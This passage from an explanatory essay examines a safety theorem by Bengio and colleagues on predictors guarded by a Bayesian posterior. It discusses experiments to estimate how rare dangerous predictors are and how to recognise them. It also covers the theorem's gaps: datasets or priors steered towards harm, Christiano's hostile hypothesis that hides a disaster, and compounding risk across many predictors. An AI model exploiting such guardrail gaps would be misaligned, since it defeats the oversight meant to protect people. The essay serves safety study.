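Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$. Researchers would initialise and train many predictors independently, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

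If none of 300 independently trained predictors were dangerous, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a share above one in a million would take about 3 million training runs that produced no dangerous predictor, which is infeasible for full-scale models. Researchers could test much smaller models in large numbers, but they would then have to argue that dangerous predictors are also rare among larger models.

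A high share of dangerous predictors among trained ones would show that the product of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but not which factor is responsible. An adversarial search is designed to find unusual cases, so a single success could mean that one predictor in ten is dangerous, or one in a trillion. Drawing random starting weights gives the right distribution for $R_{\text{shell}}$ but would almost never produce a predictor with a low loss. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that sample networks at a chosen loss, which might help.

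Testers also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor. The definition uses the posterior, which they can't calculate, so they would need a substitute, such as a small artificial world with known probabilities. They could then compare networks with similar loss and check whether gradients, or other features that training responds to, predict which networks are dangerous. A strong correlation would suggest that $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

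### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares a predictor with the posterior, so it does not protect against errors in the posterior itself. If the dataset contains nothing about a new hazard, the hazard's posterior probability may be negligible, and a predictor with the same estimate will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to steer the posterior towards harm.

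One reply to the worry about hostile hypotheses is that if the posterior attributed the data mainly to a hidden malicious agent, people could discover this by asking the predictor for its explanations. The posterior would also forecast the harm the agent was going to cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is plausible when the agent is a criminal whose plans the predictor has worked out. It doesn't address Christiano's case, in which the hostile hypothesis causes harm by giving a disaster a very low probability. A posterior dominated by that hypothesis would not forecast the disaster, and a predictor that matched that posterior would count as safe by definition.

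The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that its conditions are sufficient, but perhaps not necessary, for ruling out dangerous goals that arise inside the AI. If they aren't necessary, a predictor that fails to meet one might still be safe, but the theorem would give no assurance of it.

The result covers one predictor at a time. If a company trains 1,000 predictors, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be up to 1,000 times the bound for a single run. With the earlier example's bound of one in 5 million, that is one in 5,000. When several predictors work together, one may also rely on another's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

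They also have to assume that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, even though small increases in risk can add up. If this assumption failed, even a perfect predictor would count as dangerous. Predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ could not be small.

The suggested risk budget would divide the total allowance $A_{\text{safe}}$ among the answers. Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the system will give a million answers, and their effects on the log-odds add up. Each answer could then add at most 0.0000005 to the log-odds, which would raise a 1% risk to about 1.0000005%. The guardrail would have to detect differences of that size reliably.
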